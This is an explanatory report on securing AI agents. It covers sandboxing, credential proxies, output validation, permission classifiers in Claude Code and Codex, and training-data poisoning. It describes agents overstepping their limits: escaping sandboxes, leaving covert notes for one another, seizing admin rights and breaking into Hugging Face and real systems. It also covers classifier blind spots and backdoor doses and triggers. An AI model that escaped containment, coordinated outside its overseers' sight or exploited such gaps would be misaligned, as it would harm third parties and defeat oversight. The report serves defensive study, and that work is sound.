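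The filter may also have faults. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that flawed network filtering in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product, could let data leave through an approved server.

The safest allowlist is empty. The harness can put the two spreadsheets into the sandbox and collect the result afterwards, so the comparison program needs no network access.

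### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

Many tasks need access to another system, such as the company's order database, but the password can stay outside the sandbox, where the running code can't leak it. Cowork keeps the user's credentials on the host and gives the VM a token that lasts for one session, carries fewer rights than the user has, and can be cancelled without affecting the user's own access.

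Some sandboxes use the proxy to hide the credential altogether. Willison explains how Deno Sandbox, a hosted service, does this:

1. The developer gives the service a secret key and names the addresses where it is valid.
2. Code in the sandbox sees only a meaningless placeholder.
3. When the code sends a request to one of those addresses, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real key.

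If planted text makes the code send the placeholder somewhere else, the recipient gets nothing of value. But as long as the sandbox runs, the code can still use the key through the proxy for anything the key permits, including deleting orders if the key allows it.

Credentials therefore need narrow rights as well as safe storage. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, describes a gym's agent whose permission to call a booking service didn't limit whose reservations it could change. CoSAI recommends tying each action to a particular person, resource and condition, and allowing rights only to shrink when one agent passes work to another. The comparison program, for example, could use a token that grants read access to one supplier's orders and expires after ten minutes.

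*If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes the same choice for a Microsoft agent that maintains cloud systems. Human review makes the agent safer but less autonomous. Standing credentials, which stay valid between tasks, keep it autonomous but raise the risk. As a compromise, Microsoft moved control into the software that runs the agent's actions.

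### What isolation costs

The best-documented effect of sandboxing on users is fewer interruptions, which makes an agent more convenient. After Anthropic added a process sandbox to Claude Code, permission requests fell by 84 per cent because the agent no longer had to ask before each harmless step. This figure does not measure security.

Stronger isolation takes longer to start. Anthropic gives no figures but ranks the options from a process sandbox, which adds very little delay, to a VM, which has to boot a whole operating system. According to Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed*, containers became popular partly because VMs were heavy and slow to start, and microVMs have since narrowed the gap.

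Isolation also removes functions that users may want. Claude.ai deletes its sandbox's files after each session and can't reach the user's drive, so the agent has no lasting workspace. This is inconvenient for long projects, but deleting the files also removes anything an attacker has planted among them.

A VM can also hide the agent from the company's own security staff. Many companies install software that watches each computer for suspicious programs, but this software detects Cowork only as a single VM process and cannot inspect what runs inside it. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that the logs do not replace live monitoring.

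### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an internal test at OpenAI got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI called this the first known case of a group of automated agents carrying out an attack without authorisation.

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran in containers with no direct internet access. They sometimes needed software packages, so OpenAI let them contact an internal service that fetched packages from the internet.

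Events then unfolded over more than two months:

1. In May, agents in training runs discovered that they could leave files in the package service. They all had the same login, so agents in separate sandboxes could read one another's notes. By late May, agents had also made the service contact internet addresses for them.
2. In late June, agents gained administrator rights over the service, and on 4 July their traffic brought it down. OpenAI closed the flaws it knew of and resumed the tests on 7 July.
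3. From 8 July, agents found other ways to exchange messages and reach the internet through the service. On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the VM around their containers. One of them tried to connect to the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It then got out through the package service.
4. Between 10 and 13 July, agents used login details that they had found exposed on the internet, together with previously unknown flaws, to enter Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of its dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories.
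5. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to get from a container to the machine beneath it, and went on to gain administrator rights over one of OpenAI's research clusters. An alert that day led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected the activity with the break-in at Hugging Face.

No person directed any of this. The agents were looking for the answers to their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes.

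A simple map of the network, with an arrow from each component to every other component it can contact, would have revealed the weak point. The containers had no arrow to the internet, but they had one to the package service, which had one to the internet. Code that can take over each component along a path can reach whatever lies at the end of it. The containers' lack of direct internet access therefore did not mean that the agents couldn't reach the internet.

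### The isolation measures that followed

OpenAI announced four isolation measures that correspond closely to the failures.

| What failed | Measure | What the measure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke out of containers | High-risk or untrusted code must run in VM-based sandboxes | Flaws in the VM software |
| The package service gave agents a way around the network controls | OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces the services that such code can reach | Unknown flaws in the services that remain |
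| Getting past one set of network controls was enough to reach the internet | Two separate layers limit network access, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster | Any route that both layers allow |
| Agents with administrator rights opened new public connections into the research network | Workloads and compromised services can't change their own network limits or create new routes | An intruder who takes over the system that sets the limits |

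VMs would probably not have prevented the escape of 9 July. The agent had already taken control of a VM, and a network control then blocked it. It got out because the package service accepted its requests, which the service would have done from any kind of sandbox. The most direct remedy was to deal with the service, which OpenAI removed entirely from this research environment during its response. VMs are more useful against the kernel flaw of 19 July.

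OpenAI's argument for two network layers is that an agent has to defeat both at once. That works only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each layer has a 10 per cent chance of failing against a determined agent. If the failures are independent, both layers fail 1 per cent of the time. But if both allow traffic to one package service, and the agent has a 5 per cent chance of taking over that service, the chance of an escape is

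0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 6 per cent

Most of that risk comes from the service, and a third layer that also trusted it would barely help.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the changes brought significant costs and delays to research, but gives no figures. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August.

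Green (2026) reports in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that in September OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent used DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to reach a remote chatbot. Most networked programs need address lookups, so administrators can easily forget that they also carry data.

### Similar incidents elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, at a total of three organisations. Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so it reached those systems without escaping from a sandbox. A stronger sandbox would not have corrected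 that mistake, but trying to connect to an outside address before the tests began would have exposed it. Anthropic has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave agents internet access in its tests. OpenAI reports that AISI found two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol, including the use of an access token that another company's agent had left in public. The testers had not told the agents which uses of the internet were allowed, which AISI considers a possible cause. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, AISI also reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the open internet without escaping its sandbox.

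### Whether a sandbox can hold a very capable agent

Security specialists disagree about how much these incidents reveal about sandboxes in general. The strongest evidence against ordinary VMs comes from an experiment in Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026). A researcher at this security company told GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to break out of a VM on his own computer and read a file on the host. He counted three escapes:

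- The agent first attacked a recently disclosed flaw in the host's kernel. This crashed the computer and did not actually give the agent access, though the researcher was sure that it soon would have.
- After he updated the kernel, the agent got out through flaws that the developers had already repaired but that his version of Linux still contained.
- After he rebuilt the VM software from the newest source code, the agent worked for about 12 hours and got out again, using three previously unknown flaws and one older one.

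In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) wrote that containing an agent this way "won't work."

The computer was an easier target than a well-maintained server because it ran an old version of Linux with protections against processor flaws switched off. The last escape also depended partly on a kernel flaw fixed in the newest kernel, so a fully updated machine would have blocked that route. However, the agent might have found another, and few companies install every kernel update immediately. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a typical VM can't contain a model like this when someone has told it to escape.

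The same agent also attacked Firecracker and crashed the host, but didn't escape. Trail of Bits recommends microVMs like Firecracker, along with fast updates, narrow permissions, time limits and a fresh environment for each use. One failed attempt is very weak evidence of safety, since the formula for zero successes in n trials gives an upper bound of 95 per cent on the escape rate when n is 1. The main argument for microVMs is that they have less software to attack. Edera's *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum* uses the experiment to argue for stronger isolation, which Edera sells, though the argument doesn't depend on who is making it.

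Other specialists blame poor sandboxes more than capable models. Willison quotes Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher, who believes that an open model from 2025 with suitable software around it could have managed this sort of escape on most networks. Ptacek is guessing, and the agents at OpenAI did find previously unknown flaws. But they also benefited from a shared login and an out-of-date kernel, which ordinary maintenance would have fixed. Green criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the package service in July without repairing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

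Anthropic's experience also supports the view that established tools work. In its products, the standard VM and container software held up, and the parts that failed were ones Anthropic had written itself, such as the proxy with the allowlist. Anthropic's account, from May 2026, covers products in normal use, where an agent rarely has a reason to attack the VM software. Trail of Bits made that attack the agent's only task, which may explain why its result seems to conflict with Anthropic's. A company whose main worry is a planted instruction in a supplier's spreadsheet is closer to Anthropic's situation, at least until attackers start planting instructions that tell the agent to break out of its VM or container.

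In a passage that Willison quotes, Green describes a weakness that stronger sandboxes don't remove. OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes, yet they left instructions for one another in the shared package service, and those instructions changed what other agents did. Personal agents belonging to different people could do the same through email, Slack or shared documents. Green calls these "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs" (a worm is a program that spreads itself from one computer to the next). He adds that OpenAI has evidence of models passing on planted instructions that copy themselves, although nobody had yet seen this outside the laboratory when he wrote in September.

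How much a sandbox can be trusted depends heavily on what the task has to connect to. A program that compares two files in a microVM, with no other files and no network access, can do harm only by exploiting the microVM or writing a false result. A research agent that installs packages and searches the web can attack every service it uses. An assistant that sends email can pass on a planted instruction without breaching the sandbox, because the sandbox has to let its messages out.

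## Checking outputs and actions before they take effect

Work done inside a sandbox is useful only if some output leaves it. The comparison program returns a result, and the mail assistant writes summaries and sends messages. A browser then displays that text, a database searches for it, or a shell (the program that runs typed commands) executes it. A stranger's email may have shaped what the model wrote, so the receiving program should treat the text as untrusted, like a form filled in by a visitor to a public website. The same caution helps when there is no attack, because a model can also invent an order number or misplace a decimal point.

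### Checking text before another program uses it

If the text is meant for other software, the harness can check it against a schema, a description of the form the data must have. Suppose the mail assistant extracts invoice details for the accounts software. The schema might require a supplier number from the company's list, an invoice number of at most 20 letters and digits, an amount between 0.01 and 50,000, and no other fields. If any field fails, the harness rejects the whole record. It shouldn't guess the correct value, since a wrong guess could lead to a wrong payment.

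Even if the model service forces the output to fit a schema, the amount can still be false, as it can in a fixed-format input field. The accounts software therefore also has to compare the amount with the order.

Text for display needs encoding, which replaces characters that have a special meaning for the program showing them. In a web page, `<` starts a piece of code, so the software writes `&lt;` and the browser shows the character without acting on it. Special characters vary by destination; a spreadsheet, for example, may treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula. The encoding therefore belongs in the last step, when the destination is known. If an assistant formats its answers with headings and lists, the software can't encode everything, but it can allow a few harmless formatting tags and remove all others.

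Images need a separate rule because their addresses can carry data out and browsers load them without a click. The simplest fix is to load images only from the company's own servers, and to have the browser enforce this too in case the filter misses one. Fetching outside images through a proxy hides the employee's computer but doesn't stop the leak, because the proxy still requests the full address, including the data. Chat programs that fetch a preview of every posted link create the same problem. Anthropic says Claude Code now has a default rule against posting a link to a public data-sharing service when the address itself contains the shared content.

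Model output should never go straight to a database or a shell. The developer can write the database queries in advance and let the model choose one and supply the values as parameters. If the model has to write its own queries, a database account that can only read the necessary tables limits the damage. The harness can avoid the shell by starting one particular program directly and passing it a list of arguments, so that a semicolon in a file name can't begin a second command. The harness still has to check the arguments, because many programs treat any that start with a hyphen as options.

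A coding agent can't follow the last rule because its job includes writing and running commands, so each command has to be checked before it runs. Fixed rules usually come first, and then a person or a second model decides any cases the rules don't settle.

### Fixed rules

In Claude Code, a deny rule blocks an action, an ask rule makes the program prompt the user, and an allow rule lets the action run without a prompt. Anthropic explains that the program checks them in that order and stops at the first match. So if a company denies every command that starts with `aws`, an allow rule for one harmless `aws` command has no effect. The program enforces these rules regardless of what the model has read, while a sentence such as "never push" in the project's instruction file only influences what the model tries to do.

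Rules that match the text of a command are unreliable because the same command can be written in many ways. For example, a rule against `git push` misses a command with an option between `git` and `push`. Anthropic does not regard such rules as a security boundary and recommends a sandbox where a restriction must hold. Denying a whole tool is more reliable because Claude Code then removes it from the tools the model can call.

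Many sensible policies can't be written as permission rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), which compares the security rules in projects' instruction files with Claude Code's built-in controls, gives the example "never commit secrets". That policy depends on a file's contents, but permission rules check only commands, paths and addresses.

Allow rules tend to grow too broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written at least one for shell commands, and that many of these rules allow any command that starts a Python or Node program. Since such a program can do almost anything, these rules allow almost everything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same habit among OpenAI's own staff. One employee's settings always allowed the agent to start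 a second agent with its safeguards off.

### Human approval and fatigue

People write such rules because they get tired of answering prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, calls this approval fatigue and says users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 93 per cent of prompts at the time and 97 per cent by August. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve most of them.

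*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

Adding approval prompts can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who tires with each request. In the simulation, the safest policy sends the reviewer only some of the risky actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns designers who want software to learn from past clicks that users may approve repeatedly out of habit or because of a deadline, so repeated approval is poor evidence that they want the same action approved in future.

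### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode replaces most prompts with a second model. Each action passes through three tiers:

1. **Safe tools and the user's rules.** Reading and searching files can't change anything, so these actions run at once, as do actions that match a narrow allow rule. Claude Code sets aside very broad allow rules, such as one for all Python commands, because the riskiest commands would otherwise skip the classifier.
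2. **File edits inside the project.** These also run without review, on the reasoning that version control lets the user inspect and undo them.
3. **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests, outside tools and edits elsewhere on the computer go to the classifier.

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first produces a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the second stage receives the same input with a different final instruction and reasons step by step before it decides. This limits the slow, compute-intensive reasoning to flagged actions.

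Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tries to delete a batch of branches on the shared server. Anthropic took this case from its log of real incidents. The classifier checks the command against a list of forbidden kinds of action, then a list of exceptions, then the user's request. It treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer, so the classifier blocks the command.

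Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's instruction file. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, because the agent might argue persuasively that a bad action is safe. It also removes tool results, because they can contain text written by strangers. If a web page tells the agent to send the project's passwords to some address and the agent obeys, the classifier doesn't receive the page. It does receive the tool call, and sending passwords to an address the user didn't mention is reason enough to block it.

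Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs to the classifier. Adding explanations and tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions, which are honest attempts to help that go beyond what the user authorised. When given only tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

If the classifier doesn't see tool results and the agent cancels job "abc123", which the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job ID or made it up.

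Agents that delegate work need extra checks. A subagent receives its task from the main agent where a user's message would normally appear, so any task looks authorised to the subagent. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, and reviews the subagent's work before the main agent reads the report.

### What happens after a denial

When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. A false alarm then usually leads to one retry instead of ending a long session. But the same feedback could help a hijacked agent search for a version that passes, so Claude Code goes back to prompting the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

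In March, a run ended at that point if there was no user to ask. Under the looser rule in the current documentation, the action doesn't run but the agent continues.

A user can overrule many blocks by approving the action in the conversation, but the approval must be specific. "You can force-push" isn't enough, because a force push overwrites history on the shared server and the user hasn't named the branch. Users can also forbid actions in conversation, but the classifier has to find that message in the transcript each time, and the message may disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. A deny rule doesn't have this weakness, and Anthropic states that developers can't override one that an administrator sets centrally.

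Claude Code blocks the action if the classifier's answer doesn't fit the expected format, using the same kind of schema check as in the invoice example.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The last column gives the final rates per 10,000 cases of the same kind.

| Error | Cases | First stage only | Both stages | Per 10,000, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
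| Blocks a harmless call | 10,000 real calls by employees | 8.5% | 0.4% | 40 |
| Misses an overeager action | 52 real actions | 6.6% | 17% | 1,700 |
| Misses a data leak | 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% | 570 |

The second stage reduces false alarms from 850 to 40 in 10,000 harmless calls but lets more dangerous actions through. Whether the second stage is worth adding depends on how common dangerous actions are. If, hypothetically, 10 in every 10,000 calls were overeager, the first stage alone would miss about 0.7 of them, and both stages together would miss about 1.7. The second stage would then spare users about 810 false alarms but let through one more overeager action. That seems worthwhile for routine coding but perhaps not where a single mistake could delete a customer database.

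The false positive rate is fairly certain because it is based on 10,000 calls. The 17 per cent miss rate is less certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 9 to 30 per cent, because it is based on 9 misses in only 52 overeager actions. Those 52 actions were also found because an employee refused them or someone flagged them later, so they exclude any that nobody noticed.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force push. Anthropic had not found a change to the instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good.

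### Testers against the classifier

Whether a 17 per cent miss rate is acceptable depends on how well people would do instead. For a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

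The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), and auto mode blocked 937 (89 per cent). The testers' block rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

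| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If both checks had applied to every command, they would have blocked 943, barely more than auto mode alone. The two checks also tended to miss the same commands. Testers blocked about 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it allowed.

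With this many testers, chance can't explain the gap. The artificial setting is a bigger problem. The testers had no code of their own to lose and probably wanted to finish the task, so a developer whose own files are at risk may well look more closely. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. The fall over the session may also reflect which testers were responding, because people who approve quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The commands were designed to be clearly dangerous, which may have made them easier for the classifier to catch. It missed 11 per cent of them, compared with 17 per cent of real overeager actions, although Anthropic had also revised the classifier between the two measurements.

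People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a trip budget. Participants who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6 per cent of these. The prompts were in plain language, the sessions were short and more than a third of the actions went beyond the task, so participants had much more reason to stay alert than a developer who sees one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones.

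Yan also tested whether people do better if they set rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds actions the software asked them about. Overall, they blocked only about 40 per cent of out-of-bounds actions.

Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion as its experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

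### Single prompts and whole plans

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans for a whole task, but only 3 per cent of single permission requests. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so users can tell whether it is what they wanted, whereas a permission request often shows one line of code out of context. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that these per-command requests, the most common kind in commercial products, also give the reviewer the least information.

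The two figures measure different things, though. Users reject a plan by choosing "No, keep planning", which they do when they want a different design as well as when they see a danger. The 39 per cent therefore shows that people read plans and form an opinion. They must do this to catch a dangerous plan, but the figure doesn't show how often they would catch one.

An agent can also follow a good plan with a bad command. For example, "Remove outdated test files" can be a sensible step, but the agent may carry it out in the wrong folder. It makes sense for a person to judge the task's goal and limits, and for software to check each command against them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, similarly suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope before they start.

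### When the request doesn't set the limits

Independent tests found much higher miss rates when requests were vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks that deliberately left the target or the permitted scope unclear. Of the actions that exceeded the intended scope, 81 per cent went through. Some of these were in the second tier, edits inside the project, which the classifier doesn't review. Such edits made up 36.8 per cent of all actions that changed something. If the usual command for deleting something was missing, the agent often got the same result by editing a file. The classifier also missed 70.3 per cent of the out-of-scope actions that it did review.

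In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same tasks to find out why. They tested the checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, and found that in 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that the agent broke appeared nowhere in the request or the tool results. A user might ask the agent to delete old test files, for example, without saying that colleagues' files were off limits. The researchers then added one sentence to each request, such as a statement that the agent may delete only files in the development area that belong to Alex and to one named component. They submitted the same actions to the checkers again:

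| Product | Out-of-scope actions missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

When the agents themselves received the extra sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs. The benefit was large, but the researchers took the sentence from the answer key, so it was always complete and correct, and real users will forget things. The Claude Code figures also rest on only 24 out-of-scope actions, of which the checker missed 13, 10 and 16 in three runs.

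Using a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the checker didn't solve the problem. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the model refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats refusals as blocks. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

Yang and colleagues also measured the effect of hiding tool results from the checker, using a common test procedure with nine models. Stating the scope did not by itself reduce the misses on job cancellations, because the command contained only a number and the job's owner appeared only in an earlier tool result. With the scope stated, the checkers missed 60 per cent of the wrong cancellations when they could not see tool results and 4 per cent when they could. Anthropic leaves tool results out because they may contain planted instructions, which none of these tests included.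 One compromise would be for ordinary software to look up the owner and pass only that field to the checker. Claude Code already does something similar before commands that could discard unsaved work, by checking the project's state and giving the classifier the result.

### Codex's auto-review

OpenAI's Codex can act without approval inside a sandbox, where it has limited file access and normally no network access. It must request approval for any action outside the sandbox, and a second agent, the automated reviewer, approves or refuses the request in place of the user. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

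| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | Most shell commands, web requests and outside tools | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| What the reviewer receives | User messages, tool calls, project instructions | User messages, tool calls, tool results and the agent's visible messages |
| Repeated denials | Prompts the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
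| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

The miss rates in the last row come from different cases, so they don't show which product is safer. Each design has different weaknesses. Codex's reviewer can run read-only checks, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, so it can look up who owns a job, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written. In a synthetic test it caught 99.3 per cent of injections that tried to run outside code or leak data, though OpenAI's testers still found ways to mislead it. The reviewer never checks actions inside the sandbox, such as deleting the wrong file in the project folder.

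Yang and colleagues found another weakness in how Codex combines its judgements. The reviewer rates how clearly the user authorised an action and how much harm it could do. When the scope was stated, it gave 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. A fixed rule blocking every action with a low authorisation rating would have stopped those 16.

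OpenAI warns that auto-review is no guarantee, and in its own offices it requires the sandbox and a restricted network as well.

### Judging effects instead of commands

Both products judge a command largely by its text, and the text can hide what matters. The command `make clean` tells a program to follow the cleaning instructions in a project file. In one project these delete temporary files, and in another they could delete the source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that runs the command first and decides afterwards:

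1. It saves a copy of the sandbox's current state.
2. It runs the command in the sandbox without network access and holds back the output.
3. It condenses the record of what happened into a short report of changed files, attempted connections and any reading of passwords.
4. A model compares the report with the user's request. If it approves, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

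In 102 tasks where an ordinary-looking tool secretly damaged a file, harm occurred in 62.7 per cent with auto mode and 6.9 per cent when Caper replaced it. Caper also blocked 2 per cent of matching tasks with a harmless tool. Both checkers used an OpenAI model, so the 62.7 per cent figure may not reflect auto mode with its normal classifier. When a model had to predict the effects from the code instead of observing them, it prevented as much harm as Caper did but blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless tasks.

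The method works only for effects that the software can undo. It cannot unsend an email, for example, so Caper has to cut off the network during the trial run. An attacker could also write a tool that does nothing harmful until the trial is over, and Wu and colleagues did not test such attacks.

### High-stakes changes

Anthropic made auto mode the default in August but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers are using) themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Gusto, a payroll software company, who uses auto mode for most work but checks every tool call by hand when the agent can change production systems. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, reads everything the agent writes to other teams before it goes out, and colleagues use deny rules to block commands that delete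 whole folders. These are success stories from a vendor's website, but this division of labour between auto mode and human review is sensible.

The tester study seems to contradict the case for human review, since people caught so little. Showing them fewer prompts won't be enough to fix that, because testers blocked only 17 per cent even early in a session. The better argument for human review is that a person may have information that isn't available to the classifier. In Yang and colleagues' tests, nearly all the out-of-scope actions broke a rule that nobody had written down. For example, a database's owner may know that the sales team is using it this week, which the classifier can't work out from the transcript. The classifier can still check the same action first, so the person's judgement is an additional check.

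This argument applies only if the request reaches someone with that knowledge, in a form they can judge. No study here measured how well an expert reviews a rare, clearly explained request about their own system, so the benefit is plausible but unproven. For the mail assistant, such a request might go to the accounts team whenever a message is addressed to a new supplier. It would show the full address, each attachment's name and a warning that the message can't be recalled. The accounts team could then phone the supplier before approving it.

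## Controlling what enters training data and who can change it

Checks on an agent's actions can catch some of the harm a badly trained model does, but only when the model takes an action that looks wrong. A poisoned model can also give false answers or write faulty code, and may do so only when a particular phrase appears. Training-data controls are meant to keep poisoned data out of training, both from outsiders who plant text where developers will collect it and from anyone who can alter data a developer has already stored.

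### How little poison a backdoor needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a large model, that share is an enormous amount of text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions.

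Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the tokens in the largest model's training data and 0.0035 per cent in the smallest model's standard training set, about twenty times the share, yet the effect was much the same.

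The team found the same pattern for two more backdoors, one that switches the model from English to German and one, added during fine-tuning, that makes a model comply with harmful requests. In the fine-tuning tests, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

These results cast doubt on an official suggestion to add harmless data until it outnumbers the poisoned data. The suggestion appears in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA wrote with CISA, the FBI and security agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Adding harmless data seems to do little against simple backdoors. Training on clean data after the last poisoned document did weaken the language-switching backdoor, but slowly and unevenly.

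Producing gibberish is easy for a model to learn and mostly a nuisance. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more harmful backdoor, one that makes a command-line agent download and run an attacker's program. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then turned each into an agent using only clean data. The trigger was either a rare string planted in text the agent reads or any file path containing a certain company's name. Such a path could appear in a user's own request.

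When 0.1 per cent of the training data was poisoned, about 500,000 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 per cent of requests with such a path. The single-try rate was 50.9 per cent. The rare string was much less effective, at 10.5 per cent in 32 tries.

The rate was zero in every run with 250 documents. With 2,500 documents, it was 1.4 per cent in one run and 0.1 per cent or less in three others. The number of documents doesn't fully explain the rate here either. With the rare string, 50,000 documents produced a rate of 20.8 per cent in a 1.7-billion-parameter model but only 0.8 per cent in the 4-billion-parameter model, which was trained on more clean text. Each of these low-dose figures comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be chance.

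For one kind of fine-tuning attack, the share of poisoned examples clearly does matter. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave models a hidden bias in favor of a person, a country or a religion. Using 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as using 4,000 in a set of 10,000. So a developer can't treat 250 as a general threshold, but also can't rely on a huge data set to dilute poison.

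### From a web comment to a training set

Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data. A real attacker has to get them past the software that collects and filters web pages. In July 2026, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often that would work for comments posted on other people's websites. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

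P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

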